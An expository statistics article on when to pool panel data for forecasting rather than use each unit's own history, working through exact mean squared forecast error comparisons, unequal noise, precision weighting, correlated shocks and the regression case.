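# Pooled and unit-specific forecasts when units have different means

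## The choice between a unit's own history and the data of all units

Panel data record the same outcome for many units over the same periods, such as the earnings of several thousand workers over eight years or the revenues of a few hundred banks over six quarters. To predict each unit's next value, a forecaster has to decide whether to use the unit's own history, which is relevant but short, or the data of all units, which are plentiful but come almost entirely from other units. Statisticians treat this decision as a trade-off between bias and variance, and the answer depends on how noisy the short histories are compared with how much the units really differ.

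Suppose an analyst has five years of annual house-price growth for each of 300 cities and must forecast next year's growth in every one. In one city, prices grew by 9, 2, 7, 4 and 8 percent, an average of 6 percent. The average across all cities and years was 3 percent. For this city, the analyst could reasonably forecast 6 percent, because that is the city's own average, or 3 percent, because five such scattered numbers are weak evidence that the city differs from the rest.

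Panels of this shape are common. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, forecast house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas and inflation in 187 subcategories of consumer prices. They note that economists often use panels for estimation but still forecast mostly with a separate model for each unit or with small systems of a few variables. Giacomini, Lee and Sarpietro (2026), in *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects*, give other examples, including workers' incomes, bank revenues, and the "value added" of individual teachers. A history may be short because nobody collected earlier data, or because a forecaster who suspects that a new regulation changed how banks earn money discards everything from before it.

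### The means-only model

The simplest model in which the choice arises has no predictors at all. Let $y_{it}$ be the outcome of unit $i$ in period $t$, with $N$ units and $T$ periods of history:

$$y_{it} = \mu_i + \varepsilon_{it}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,N, \quad t = 1,\dots,T+1.$$

The unit mean $\mu_i$ is the level around which unit $i$'s outcomes vary. The noise $\varepsilon_{it}$ is everything else that affects the unit's outcome in period $t$. It has mean zero and variance $\sigma_i^2$, which may differ across units, and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average of these variances over the $N$ units. The forecaster sees the outcomes in periods 1 to $T$ and wants to predict $y_{i,T+1}$.

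The model assumes that noise is independent over time, so an unusually good year does not help predict the next one. It also assumes that noise is independent across units, which rules out a national boom that lifts every city at once. This matters for pooling because averaging over 300 cities cancels only the shocks that the cities do not share. The model also holds each $\mu_i$ constant through the forecast period.

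House prices break most of these conditions. Growth has momentum, and interest rates move all cities together. The model is still the right place to start because its units differ only in their means and noise variances, which makes it easy to see how much ignoring the different means worsens forecasts. Giacomini and colleagues use the same equation as their baseline. Pesaran and colleagues use a regression in which each unit has an intercept and a set of slopes on predictors. Without the predictors, the intercept is the unit mean.

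### The two extreme forecasts

The unit-specific forecast is the unit's own average:

$$\bar y_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_{it}.$$

The pooled forecast is the average of every observation in the panel, and it is the same number for every unit:

$$\bar y = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_{it}.$$

For the city above, $\bar y_i = 6$ is the mean of five observations and $\bar y = 3$ is the mean of 1,500, including the city's five. Fitting a single constant by least squares gives $\bar y_i$ when the data are the city's own and $\bar y$ when they are the whole panel.

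Much of the literature calls unit-specific forecasts "individual" forecasts. *Panel Data Forecasting*, a review of the field by Pick and Timmermann (2024), uses "zero pooling" for unit-specific forecasts and "full pooling" for pooled ones. Between these two extremes, a forecaster can take a weighted average of $\bar y_i$ and $\bar y$, which statisticians call a shrinkage forecast.

### Squared error and its three parts

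Comparing forecasts requires a measure of loss, usually the squared error, $(y_{i,T+1} - f_i)^2$ for a forecast $f_i$. A miss of four points counts four times as much as a miss of two, and overestimates and underestimates of the same size count equally.

Squared error also suits these forecasts because both estimate a unit's mean. A forecaster minimizes expected squared error by reporting the mean of the possible outcomes, and expected absolute error by reporting the median. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) calls each measure "consistent" for its own target. It also warns that the absolute percentage error, popular in business, rewards forecasts that are severely too low. In the means-only model, the mean of the possible outcomes is $\mu_i$, so an analyst who knew $\mu_i$ could do no better under squared error than to forecast it.

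The mean squared forecast error, or MSFE, is the expected value of the squared error. The expectation runs over the noise in the history, which moves the forecast, and over the noise in the next period, which moves the outcome. For either average it splits into three parts:

$$\text{MSFE}_i = E\big[(y_{i,T+1}-f_i)^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma_i^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(f_i)}_{\text{estimation variance}} + \underbrace{\big(E[f_i]-\mu_i\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}.$$

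The parts add up because next period's noise is independent of the history used to make the forecast. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives the same split for prediction in general, where bias comes from a misspecified model and estimation variance comes from fitting the model to only a sample.

To separate the last two parts, suppose the true mean of the analyst's city is 5 and the same five years are run many times with fresh noise. The city's own average might be 6 in one run, 4.1 in the next and 5.3 in another. These values centre on 5, so the unit-specific forecast has no bias, but they vary from run to run, and their variance is the estimation variance. The pooled average barely changes between runs because it uses 1,500 observations. If it centres on 3, however, it is about two points too low for this city in every run, which gives a bias of −2 and a squared bias of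 4. More years of data would reduce the variance of the city's own average but would not remove the pooled average's bias.

The noise term $\sigma_i^2$ is the error that would remain even if the forecaster knew the true mean. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls it "irreducible error" and frames the practical question as whether a forecaster can accept some bias in return for a large enough reduction in variance. Noise is the same for both forecasts, so it cancels in the difference between their MSFEs. It does not cancel in ratios, which researchers often report. If the noise variance is 9 and a better method cuts the sum of the other two terms from 2 to 1, the MSFE falls from 11 to 10, or about 9 percent. With a noise variance of 99, the same improvement lowers the MSFE by about 1 percent. A small percentage gain may therefore reflect either a poor method or a noisy outcome.

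Noise also makes a unit's own history a less reliable guide to its mean. The shocks that make a city's next year hard to predict are of the same kind as those that affected its past five years, so a noisier city's five-year average tends to be further from its mean.

### One unit, or the average over units

The formula above is for a single unit. With $N$ units there are $N$ such numbers, and a common summary is their plain average:

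$$\text{average MSFE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{MSFE}_i.$$

The forecast that is most accurate on average across cities can differ from the one that is most accurate for a particular city. If a second city has a true mean of 3.5, the pooled forecast of about 3 has a squared bias of only 0.25 there, compared with 4 in the first city. If both cities are equally noisy, their own averages have the same estimation variance, so pooling may well be better for the second city and worse for the first. The average MSFE over all 300 cities combines such cases, so it doesn't show which forecast to use for any particular city. The biases of the pooled forecast sum to zero across units, but the average MSFE contains the squared biases, which do not cancel.

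The right measure of accuracy depends on what the forecaster needs. Giacomini and colleagues distinguish "individual loss" from "aggregate loss", and argue that a school district deciding whether to dismiss a teacher needs accuracy for that teacher. Pick and Timmermann describe one forecaster who cares about the average over units, another who mainly wants to avoid a terrible forecast for any single unit, and a third who, like the holder of a portfolio, cares about the joint distribution of the errors. The plain average weights every unit equally, but a lender with most of its mortgages in twenty cities would want to give those cities more weight. The average also requires comparable units. If squared errors for bank revenues are averaged in dollars, the largest banks will almost entirely determine the result.

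### Fixed means and means drawn from a distribution

How much bias the pooled forecast carries depends on how far apart the unit means lie, and there are two ways to define that spread. One treats the $N$ means as fixed, unknown numbers and measures the variance among them:

$$S^2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2, \qquad \bar\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu_i.$$

The other approach treats each $\mu_i$ as a random draw from a distribution with variance $\tau^2$. Then $\tau^2$ describes the process that generates units, while $S^2$ describes the units actually drawn. $S^2$ equals $\tau^2$ on average over repeated draws, and the two are usually close in a panel of several hundred units.

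With few units, $S^2$ and $\tau^2$ can differ greatly. Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, calls them the finite-population and superpopulation variances and gives the extreme case of two groups with a great deal of data on each. The analyst then knows both means almost exactly, and so knows $S^2$, which is half the squared difference between them, but knows very little about $\tau^2$, because two draws are poor evidence about a whole distribution. Gelman suggests that the finite population seems more meaningful for the 50 US states, while the superpopulation is of interest for the subjects of a psychology experiment, who stand in for people in general. A published reply, *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"*, objects that researchers seldom want the finite-population variance, and that even the 50 states usually serve as a sample from some larger hypothetical population. That may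 be true of research into general laws, but it applies less to a forecaster with 300 particular cities, since the bias of the pooled forecast depends on the actual means of those cities. A forecaster who expects to add a new city next year has more use for $\tau^2$.

Econometricians also differ on whether to treat unit-specific parameters as random or fixed, though mostly for regression slopes rather than means. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2022), in *Forecasting With Panel Data*, an earlier version of their study, let each unit's coefficients vary randomly around a common value. Kutta, Schumann and Dette (2025), in *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy*, hold them fixed because, in a panel with many units and long histories, random variation in the coefficients would otherwise contribute far more than noise in the outcomes to uncertainty about which forecast is better. Holding them fixed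 also avoids assumptions about the shape of the coefficients' distribution. Giacomini and colleagues keep random means but give each unit its own variance around the common centre, so no single $\tau^2$ applies to all.

The meaning of "bias" depends on whether the unit means are treated as fixed or random, which can confuse readers comparing papers. With fixed means, the pooled forecast is biased for any unit whose mean differs from $\bar\mu$. If the means are random, the expected gap between a unit's mean and the pooled forecast is zero before the means are drawn. Pesaran and colleagues can therefore call both forecasts unbiased and count the differences between units as part of the variance of the forecast error. But once a particular city's mean has been drawn, the gap between it and the pooled forecast is a bias in forecasting that city, just as it is with fixed means.

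### Why unequal means do not rule out pooling

Pooling can give the better forecast even when the unit means differ, so a test of whether they are all equal doesn't settle the choice. The second city's true mean is 3.5 and the pooled forecast is about 3, an error of half a point. An average of the city's own five years, with a noise variance of 9, can easily miss by a full point or more. Shmueli makes the same argument about regression, where a model that wrongly leaves out a predictor can forecast better than the correct model when the data are noisy, the omitted effect is small or the sample is short. Kutta and colleagues add that in panels with many units, equality tests become so powerful that they detect trivial differences and discourage pooling where it would help. The choice depends on whether the differences between units would add more forecast error than pooling removes by reducing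 estimation variance.

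## The exact error comparison when units differ only in their means

In the means-only model, both sides of this trade-off have exact formulas. They follow in a few lines of algebra from the assumptions already made, chiefly that noise is independent over time and across units. They don't require normal noise or a large panel. The independent case comes first, followed by correlation across units, which most real panels have and which changes the result in a simple way.

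For example, five shops have mean weekly sales of 9, 9.5, 10, 10.5 and 11 thousand dollars, and the noise variance is 4 in each. Sales in a typical week are therefore about 2 thousand dollars above or below the shop's mean, which is as large as the gap between the highest and lowest means. The forecaster sees $T$ weeks of sales from every shop and predicts each shop's sales for the next week.

### The two forecast errors

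Substituting the model into the unit's own average gives

$$\bar y_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu_i + \varepsilon_{it}) = \mu_i + \bar\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\bar\varepsilon_i$ is the average of the unit's $T$ past shocks. The variances of independent shocks add, so the sum of the shocks has variance $T\sigma_i^2$. Dividing the sum by $T$ divides its variance by $T^2$, which leaves $\sigma_i^2/T$. The forecast error is next period's shock minus this average, $\varepsilon_{i,T+1} - \bar\varepsilon_i$. The two parts are independent, so their variances add as well:

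$$\text{MSFE}_i^{\text{own}} = \sigma_i^2 + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{T} = \sigma_i^2\left(1+\frac{1}{T}\right).$$

The first term is next period's noise and the second is estimation variance. With one past observation the second term is as large as the first, and with ten it is a tenth as large. The formula doesn't depend on the other units or how many there are, so this forecast is equally accurate in a panel of five units or five thousand. For each shop at $T=5$, the MSFE is $4 + 0.8 = 4.80$.

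The pooled forecast averages the unit averages:

$$\bar y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\bar y_j = \bar\mu + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\bar\varepsilon_j.$$

It centres on $\bar\mu$, the mean of the unit means, and its variance is

$$\text{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\sigma_j^2}{T} = \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{N^2T} = \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{NT}.$$

When the forecaster uses $\bar y$ for unit $i$, the error has three parts: the fixed gap $\mu_i - \bar\mu$, next period's shock, and the average of everyone's past shocks. The last two have mean zero and are independent of each other, so all cross-products vanish in expectation:

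$$\text{MSFE}_i^{\text{pool}} = \sigma_i^2 + (\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2 + \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{N^2T}.$$

The middle term is the squared bias, and the last is the estimation variance of the pooled average. When all units have equal noise, this variance is $1/N$ of the estimation variance of a unit's own average. For the five shops at $T=5$, it is 0.16.

The table applies both formulas to the shops.

| Weeks of history | Own average, every shop | Pooled, shop with mean 10 | Pooled, shops with means 9.5 and 10.5 | Pooled, shops with means 9 and 11 | Pooled, average over shops |
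|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.33 | 4.27 | 4.52 | 5.27 | 4.77 |
| 5 | 4.80 | 4.16 | 4.41 | 5.16 | 4.66 |
| 10 | 4.40 | 4.08 | 4.33 | 5.08 | 4.58 |
| 20 | 4.20 | 4.04 | 4.29 | 5.04 | 4.54 |

More weeks of data help the own average much more than the pooled one. From 3 to 20 weeks, the own average's error falls by 1.13 and the pooled average's by 0.23, because the pooled forecast's main problem is bias, which more weeks do not reduce.

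### Which units gain from pooling

Since next period's noise cancels, the pooled forecast has the lower MSFE for unit $i$ when

$$(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2 < \frac{\sigma_i^2}{T} - \frac{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}{N^2T}.$$

The left side is the squared bias that pooling adds, and the right side is the estimation variance that it removes. With equal noise variances, the right side simplifies to $(1-1/N)\,\sigma^2/T$, which is $3.2/T$ for the shops. The shops with means of 9 and 11 have a squared bias of 1, so they gain from pooling only with three weeks of history or less. Those at 9.5 and 10.5 have a squared bias of 0.25 and gain with up to twelve weeks. The shop at 10 gains with any length of history, because pooling lowers the variance of its estimate without adding bias.

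The same condition determines which forecast is better for each of the two cities introduced earlier. In a panel of 300 cities with five years of data and a noise variance of 9, the right side of the condition is 1.79, so pooling helps every city whose mean is within about 1.3 points of the overall mean. If the overall mean is 3, a city with a mean of 5 is outside that range and would gain from pooling only if it had one or two years of data. A city with a mean of 3.5 would gain even with 35 years. An analyst who knew how far each city's mean was from the overall mean would not need either forecast.

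### The rule for the average over units

Averaging the squared biases over units gives $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2 = \frac{N-1}{N}S^2$, because $S^2$ has divisor $N-1$. The two average MSFEs are therefore

$$\text{own: } \bar\sigma^2 + \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{T}, \qquad \text{pooled: } \bar\sigma^2 + \frac{N-1}{N}S^2 + \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{NT}.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the average gain from pooling:

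$$\text{gain} = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\left(\frac{\bar\sigma^2}{T} - S^2\right).$$

The first factor is positive for any panel with at least two units, so the sign of the gain depends only on the second. Pooling has the lower average MSFE exactly when

$$S^2 < \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{T}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad T < \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{S^2}.$$

The ratio $\bar\sigma^2/S^2$ is the break-even history length. The squared deviations of the shops' means sum to 2.5, so $S^2 = 2.5/4 = 0.625$ and the break-even length is $4/0.625 = 6.4$ weeks. Pooling is better on average with six weeks of data or fewer, and the shops' own averages are better with seven or more. At five weeks the average MSFE is 4.80 for own averages and 4.66 for pooling. At ten weeks it is 4.40 for own averages and 4.58 for pooling. The table shows that the three middle shops still gain from pooling at ten weeks, but the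 two outer shops lose more in total than those three gain.

Pooling is better when the standard deviation of the unit means is smaller than the standard error of a unit's own average. At five weeks these are 0.79 and 0.89 for the shops, so pooling is better. Doubling the gaps between the means would quadruple $S^2$ and cut the break-even length to 1.6 weeks. One forecast is clearly better unless the standard deviation and standard error are of similar size, which is why Kutta and colleagues develop their theory for differences between units that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, as the standard error does.

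The number of units drops out of the rule because it affects how much the forecaster gains or loses by pooling, but not which of the two happens. The pooled average includes the unit's own data with weight $1/N$, so replacing the unit's own average with the pooled one removes a fraction $1-1/N$ of the average estimation variance and adds the same fraction of $S^2$. This fraction is one half with two units and nearly one with 300.

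Approximations that drop the pooled forecast's estimation variance lose this cancellation. Pick and Timmermann put that variance into a remainder that vanishes as $N$ grows, which is harmless in the large panels they consider. For the five shops, dropping the variance would mean comparing an average squared bias of 0.5 with $4/T$, which would give a break-even length of 8 weeks instead of 6.4. Pesaran and colleagues likewise compare the error from estimation with the error from heterogeneity in the limit of many units, for regressions in general. With a constant as the only predictor, their two terms become $\bar\sigma^2/T$ and $\tau^2$.

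The rule also holds when the unit means are random draws, with $\tau^2$ in place of $S^2$, if the expected error averages over the draws as well as the noise. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) prove this version in *Model-sharing Games*, a paper on federated learning, where organizations such as hospitals train a shared model without exchanging raw data. In their example, three hospitals each estimate their own mean from 5 observations, with a noise variance of 10 and a variance of 1 between hospital means. The expected squared error, leaving out next-period noise, is 2 for a hospital alone, 1.5 for a pair that pools and about 1.3 for all three together. With 25 observations each, the errors are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, so the order reverses. The break-even number of observations is 10 for groups of any size, and a group of intermediate size is never best because the error steadily rises or steadily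 falls as the group grows. That last result holds only if the hospitals don't know which of them are similar. A forecaster who knew that two of the five shops had nearly the same mean could do well by pooling just those two.

### Unequal noise

The rule for the average remains exact when some units are noisier than others, since it depends on the noise variances only through their average, $\bar\sigma^2$. But the gains from pooling can then be very uneven, which the average does not show. Suppose the noise variance of the middle shop rises from 4 to 24 and the others stay at 4. The average noise variance becomes 8 and the break-even length doubles to 12.8 weeks. With ten weeks of data, pooling now has the lower average MSFE, 8.66 against 8.80. Yet pooling gives four of the five shops worse forecasts than their own data would. The noisy shop gains 2.24, the shops at 9.5 and 10.5 each lose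 0.01, and the outer two each lose 0.76. The noisiest units have the most influence on the plain average of squared errors, and they also have the most to gain from other units' data.

Two units are enough to see what noise alone does. Let their means differ by $d$. The pooled average centres halfway between them, so each has a squared bias of $d^2/4$, and the estimation variance of the pooled average is $(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/(4T)$. Unit 1 gains from pooling when

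$$\frac{d^2}{4} + \frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{4T} < \frac{\sigma_1^2}{T}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad d^2 < \frac{3\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2}{T}.$$

If unit 2 has more than three times the noise variance of unit 1, the right side is negative, so no value of $d$ satisfies the condition. Unit 1 then loses from pooling even if the two means are identical. Suppose two shops have the same mean, noise variances of 1 and 9, and five weeks of data each. Pooling raises the first shop's MSFE from 1.20 to 1.50 and lowers the second shop's from 10.80 to 9.50. The first shop loses, even though pooling adds no bias, because its own average is a better estimate of the common mean than an equal mixture of the two shops' averages.

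Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Model Averaging*, give a general formula for the error of any weighted average of two units' means. The condition above is the equal-weight case. An equal mixture helps a unit exactly when the other unit's average, used alone, would estimate the unit's mean with less than three times the mean squared error of the unit's own average. The other unit's average can therefore be considerably less accurate than the unit's own and still be worth including. Equal weights are seldom the best choice, and finding better ones is part of the topic of forecasts that combine the two sources.

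When all means are equal, the squared bias in the unit-level condition is zero, so pooling makes a unit's forecast less accurate only if its noise variance satisfies $\sigma_i^2 < \bar\sigma^2/N$. This threshold falls as the panel grows, from a fifth of the average noise variance with five units to a three-hundredth with 300.

Histories of unequal length have much the same effect as unequal noise. A panel in which every unit has $T$ periods rules them out, but missing years and late entrants are common in practice. A unit with 25 observations has as precise an average as a unit with 5 observations and a fifth of the noise variance. But pooling all observations gives the longer history more weight, which moves the pooled average towards that unit's mean. Donahue and Kleinberg's second example has two hospitals with 5 observations each and one with 25. When all three pool, the expected squared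 error of the small hospitals falls from 2 to 1.55 and that of the large one rises slightly, from 0.40 to 0.41. The small hospitals' error would be lower still, at 1.5, if they pooled only with each other, because the large hospital supplies five-sevenths of the data when all three pool.

*Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2021) uses this comparison to choose which units to pool. The forecaster starts with the unit that has the fewest observations and adds units in order of increasing sample size, stopping when the next unit would raise its own expected error by joining. The remaining units keep their own averages. This grouping minimizes the total expected error, weighted by each unit's number of observations. The result again assumes that nothing is known about which means are close together.

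### Weighting units by their precision

A pooled average need not give every unit the same weight. Inverse-variance weighting gives each unit's average a weight proportional to $1/\sigma_j^2$:

$$\bar y_w = \frac{\sum_j \bar y_j/\sigma_j^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}, \qquad \text{Var}(\bar y_w) = \frac{1}{T\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}.$$

When noise is independent, the weights in $\bar y_w$ give the smallest variance of any weights that sum to one. The sum $\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2$ contains $1/\sigma_i^2$ plus other positive terms, so the variance of $\bar y_w$ is below $\sigma_i^2/T$ for every unit $i$. When all means are equal, pooling with these weights therefore lowers every unit's MSFE, even for the unit with the least noise. For the two shops with noise variances of 1 and 9, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and the estimation variance is 0.18. The quiet shop's MSFE is 1.18, slightly better than the 1.20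 it had alone, and the noisy shop's is 9.18.

When the means differ, the weights also change what the pooled average estimates. It now centres on

$$\mu_w = \frac{\sum_j \mu_j/\sigma_j^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2},$$

which lies closer to the means of the quiet units than $\bar\mu$ does. Rice, Higgins and Lumley (2018), in *A re-evaluation of fixed-effect(s) meta-analysis*, discuss the same quantity in medical research, where analysts combine the results of several studies with these weights. Many textbooks say that the method is valid only if all studies have the same true effect. Rice and colleagues show that it needs no such assumption, because with unequal effects it still estimates a well-defined average, in which each study counts according to the information it contributes. Whether anyone wants that average is a separate matter. A forecaster wants whichever centre gives small errors, and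 $\mu_w$ is a good centre for quiet units and a poor one for noisy units with unusual means.

With two units, this division of the bias works out neatly. The squared bias is $d^2\sigma_1^4/(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)^2$ for unit 1, and the same with $\sigma_2^4$ for unit 2. Putting these into the comparison with the own average gives both units the same condition:

$$d^2 < \frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{T}.$$

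Under precision-weighted pooling of two units, the quiet unit gains less from lower variance but also takes on less bias. These differences offset exactly, so both units break even at the same gap between their means. The two shops both gain if their means differ by less than 1.41 and both lose if the gap is larger. Under equal weights, the noisy shop gains up to a gap of 2.28 and the quiet shop never gains. With more than two units, precision-weighted pooling can hurt units far from $\mu_w$ while helping others.

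In a large panel, precision weighting can reduce the error only slightly. With 300 cities, an average noise variance of 9 and five years of data, the plain pooled average has an estimation variance of only 0.006, so better weights cannot reduce the error by more than that. But they add $(\mu_w-\bar\mu)^2$ to the average squared bias, because $\bar\mu$ is the centre with the smallest average squared distance from the unit means. If cities with less noise tend to grow more slowly, and this puts $\mu_w$ more than 0.08 points from $\bar\mu$, the weighting makes forecasts worse on average. The forecaster would also have to estimate the weights. With five observations and normal noise, the standard error of an estimated noise variance is about 70 percent of the true value, so some cities would receive large weights merely because their growth happened to vary little in those five years.

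### Noise that units share

A week of bad weather lowers sales in all five shops at once. The simplest way to represent such shocks is to suppose that every unit has noise variance $\sigma^2$ and that the noise of any two units in the same period has correlation $\rho$. Noise remains independent over time. The own average has the same estimation variance as before, $\sigma^2/T$. The variance of the pooled average now includes a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$ for each of the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs of units:

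$$\text{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2T} = \frac{\sigma^2}{T}\cdot\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}.$$

Repeating the subtraction with this variance gives an average gain from pooling of

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\left(\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{T} - S^2\right),$$

so pooling has the lower average MSFE when

$$S^2 < \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{T}.$$

The number of units again drops out of the rule. For positive $\rho$, each shock behaves like the sum of a common part with variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and a unit-specific part with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The common part moves the unit's own average and the pooled average by the same amount, so it is no reason to prefer either. The rule therefore compares $S^2$ with the contribution of the unit-specific parts.

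A correlation of 0.5 halves the shops' break-even length from 6.4 weeks to 3.2. At five weeks, the pooled forecast has an average MSFE of 4.98, against 4.80 for the own averages, so an analyst who assumed independent noise would wrongly choose to pool. With five weeks of history, pooling has the higher error once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.22.

Real correlations differ from pair to pair, but the same algebra works with their average. If $\bar c$ is the average covariance over all pairs of units, pooling is better when $S^2 < (\bar\sigma^2-\bar c)/T$, even if the noise variances are unequal. Shocks confined to a region therefore hardly affect the choice in a large panel. Suppose 300 cities with equal noise variances form 30 regions of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within regions and none between them. Only 9 of each city's 299 partners share its regional shocks, so the average correlation is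 0.015 and the break-even length falls by 1.5 percent. A national shock that produced a correlation of 0.5 between every pair would halve the break-even length.

### What a large number of units can and cannot cure

Adding units does not reduce the bias. Pooling ten weeks of data from the five shops raises the average MSFE by 0.18 compared with own averages. If the chain had thousands of shops with the same $S^2$ and the same noise, this loss would rise to nearly 0.225, because each shop's own data would have almost no weight in its forecast. With five weeks of data, the gain from pooling would grow in the same proportion, from 0.14 to almost 0.175. Pesaran and colleagues prove for regressions that the loss from ignoring differences between units remains even when both $N$ and $T$ grow without limit.

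A large panel can make the estimation variance of the pooled average negligible, provided that the units' shocks are not too closely related. Chudik, Pesaran and Tosetti (2009), in *Weak and Strong Cross Section Dependence and Estimation of Large Panels*, make this condition precise. They call dependence between units weak if, for any weights that do not let a few units dominate, the weighted average across units converges to its expected value as $N$ grows. Independent noise meets this definition, and so do regional shocks when regions stay small relative to the panel. Equal correlation between all pairs does not, because the variance of the pooled average then approaches $\rho\sigma^2/T$ instead of zero.

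For 300 cities with five years of data and a noise variance of 9, the pooled average has a variance of 0.006 if noise is independent and 0.54 if the noise in every pair of cities has a correlation of 0.3. In the second case, the 1,500 observations give an estimate of the overall mean about as precise as 17 independent ones would. Kutta and colleagues find that the pooled forecast's estimation variance shrinks in proportion to $1/(NT)$, but they assume that dependence between units fades quickly with their distance in the panel, which rules out a shock that hits all units alike. Pesaran and colleagues regard strong dependence as a sign that the forecasting model has left out a common factor.

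Five years of high growth in house prices across the country could reflect a high long-run average or five years of good luck. Every city shared that luck, so we need data on more years to distinguish the two, and adding cities does not help. Each city's own average contains the same luck, so using it instead of the pooled average would not remove this error either.

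## The comparison when forecasts use predictors and past outcomes

A shop manager who has booked next week's advertising or seen last week's sales would want to use that information in a forecast, usually through a regression. The forecaster must then estimate slopes as well as levels, and can estimate each from the unit's own history or from the whole panel. There is still a trade-off between estimation error and differences between units, but both now depend on the predictors.

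### The regression model

Pesaran and colleagues analyse this case in the final version of their study, which appeared in the journal *Quantitative Economics* in 2026. Their model is

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_i'x_{it} + \varepsilon_{it} = \theta_i'w_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $x_{it}$ is a list of $k$ predictors, $\alpha_i$ is the unit's intercept and $\beta_i$ contains its slopes. In the second form, which is shorthand, $w_{it}$ is a 1 stacked on top of the predictors, and $\theta_i$ is the intercept stacked on top of the slopes. The subscript $t$ is the period of the outcome, so the forecaster must know $x_{i,T+1}$ by the end of period $T$.

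Each unit's parameters are $\theta_i = \theta + \eta_i$, where $\theta$ is the population average and $\eta_i$ is the unit's deviation from it. The deviations have covariance matrix $\Omega$, which corresponds to $\tau^2$ in the case of means. Noise is again independent over time and across units. The predictors are stationary, so their averages and variances stay constant over time. They may depend on past noise but not on current or future noise, so last period's outcome can be a predictor. Econometricians call such predictors weakly exogenous. A strictly exogenous predictor, such as the weather, is unrelated to past, current and future noise.

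The unit-specific forecast uses parameters estimated by a least-squares regression on the unit's own $T$ periods, and the pooled forecast uses parameters from one regression on all $NT$ observations. Each forecast is the product of the estimated parameters and the unit's own $w_{i,T+1}$, so pooled forecasts now differ between units whose predictors differ.

### Propositions 1 and 2

Proposition 1 gives the average squared error of the unit-specific forecasts in a large panel:

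$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \hat e_{i,T+1}^2 \;\approx\; \bar\sigma^2 + \frac{h}{T}.$$

The second term is the cost of estimating every unit's parameters separately. When the predictors are strictly exogenous,

$$h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma_i^2\, E\big[w_{i,T+1}'Q_i^{-1}w_{i,T+1}\big], \qquad Q_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T w_{it}w_{it}'.$$

The matrix $Q_i$ measures how much the predictors varied in the unit's history. If advertising hardly changed over ten weeks, those weeks provide little information about its effect, and $h$ is large. The spread of parameters across units does not appear, because a unit's own regression uses only that unit's data.

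If next period's predictors resemble past ones, $h$ is roughly $(k+1)\bar\sigma^2$, so each parameter costs about $\bar\sigma^2/T$. Short histories cost more than that. For predictors that are normally distributed and independent over time, a standard calculation gives an exact estimation cost of

$$\sigma_i^2\left[\frac{1}{T} + \left(1+\frac{1}{T}\right)\frac{k}{T-k-2}\right].$$

With four predictors and 20 periods, this is 35 percent of the noise variance, compared with 5 percent for the unit's own average. With ten periods, it is 120 percent. With six or fewer, either the expected squared error is infinite or there are too few observations to run the regression. Pesaran and colleagues therefore require $T$ to exceed a minimum that depends on the data.

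Proposition 2 gives the average squared error of the pooled forecasts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \tilde e_{i,T+1}^2 \;\approx\; \bar\sigma^2 + \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N E\big[(w_{i,T+1}'\eta_i)^2\big] - \bar q'\bar Q^{-1}\bar q.$$

The first part of $\Delta$ is the average squared gap between a forecast that uses the average parameters and one that uses the unit's true parameters. The second part is zero unless parameters are related to predictors, a case explained below. Neither longer histories nor more units reduce $\Delta$. Both propositions are approximations with a random remainder that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so they are more accurate for panels of hundreds of units than for panels of five.

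Subtracting one error from the other and dividing by the unit-specific error gives the relative difference, which in a large panel tends to

$$\frac{\Delta - h/T}{\bar\sigma^2 + h/T}.$$

Pooling has the lower average error when this ratio is negative, which happens when $\Delta < h/T$. As $T$ grows, estimation error disappears and the ratio tends to $\Delta/\bar\sigma^2$, which cannot be negative.

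With only a constant as predictor, $h=\bar\sigma^2$ and $\Delta=\tau^2$, so the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\tau^2 - \bar\sigma^2/T}{\bar\sigma^2(1+1/T)},$$

which is negative exactly when $T<\bar\sigma^2/\tau^2$, the means-only rule. For a large chain of shops with a noise variance of 4 and a variance of 0.625 between shop means, the loss from pooling approaches 15.6 percent with very long histories.

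The same comparison applies if the forecaster pools only within groups known beforehand, such as industries or states. Then $\Delta$ measures differences within groups, which may be much smaller than those across the whole panel. Pesaran and colleagues add that each group must contain enough units, and that its units must not share strong common shocks.

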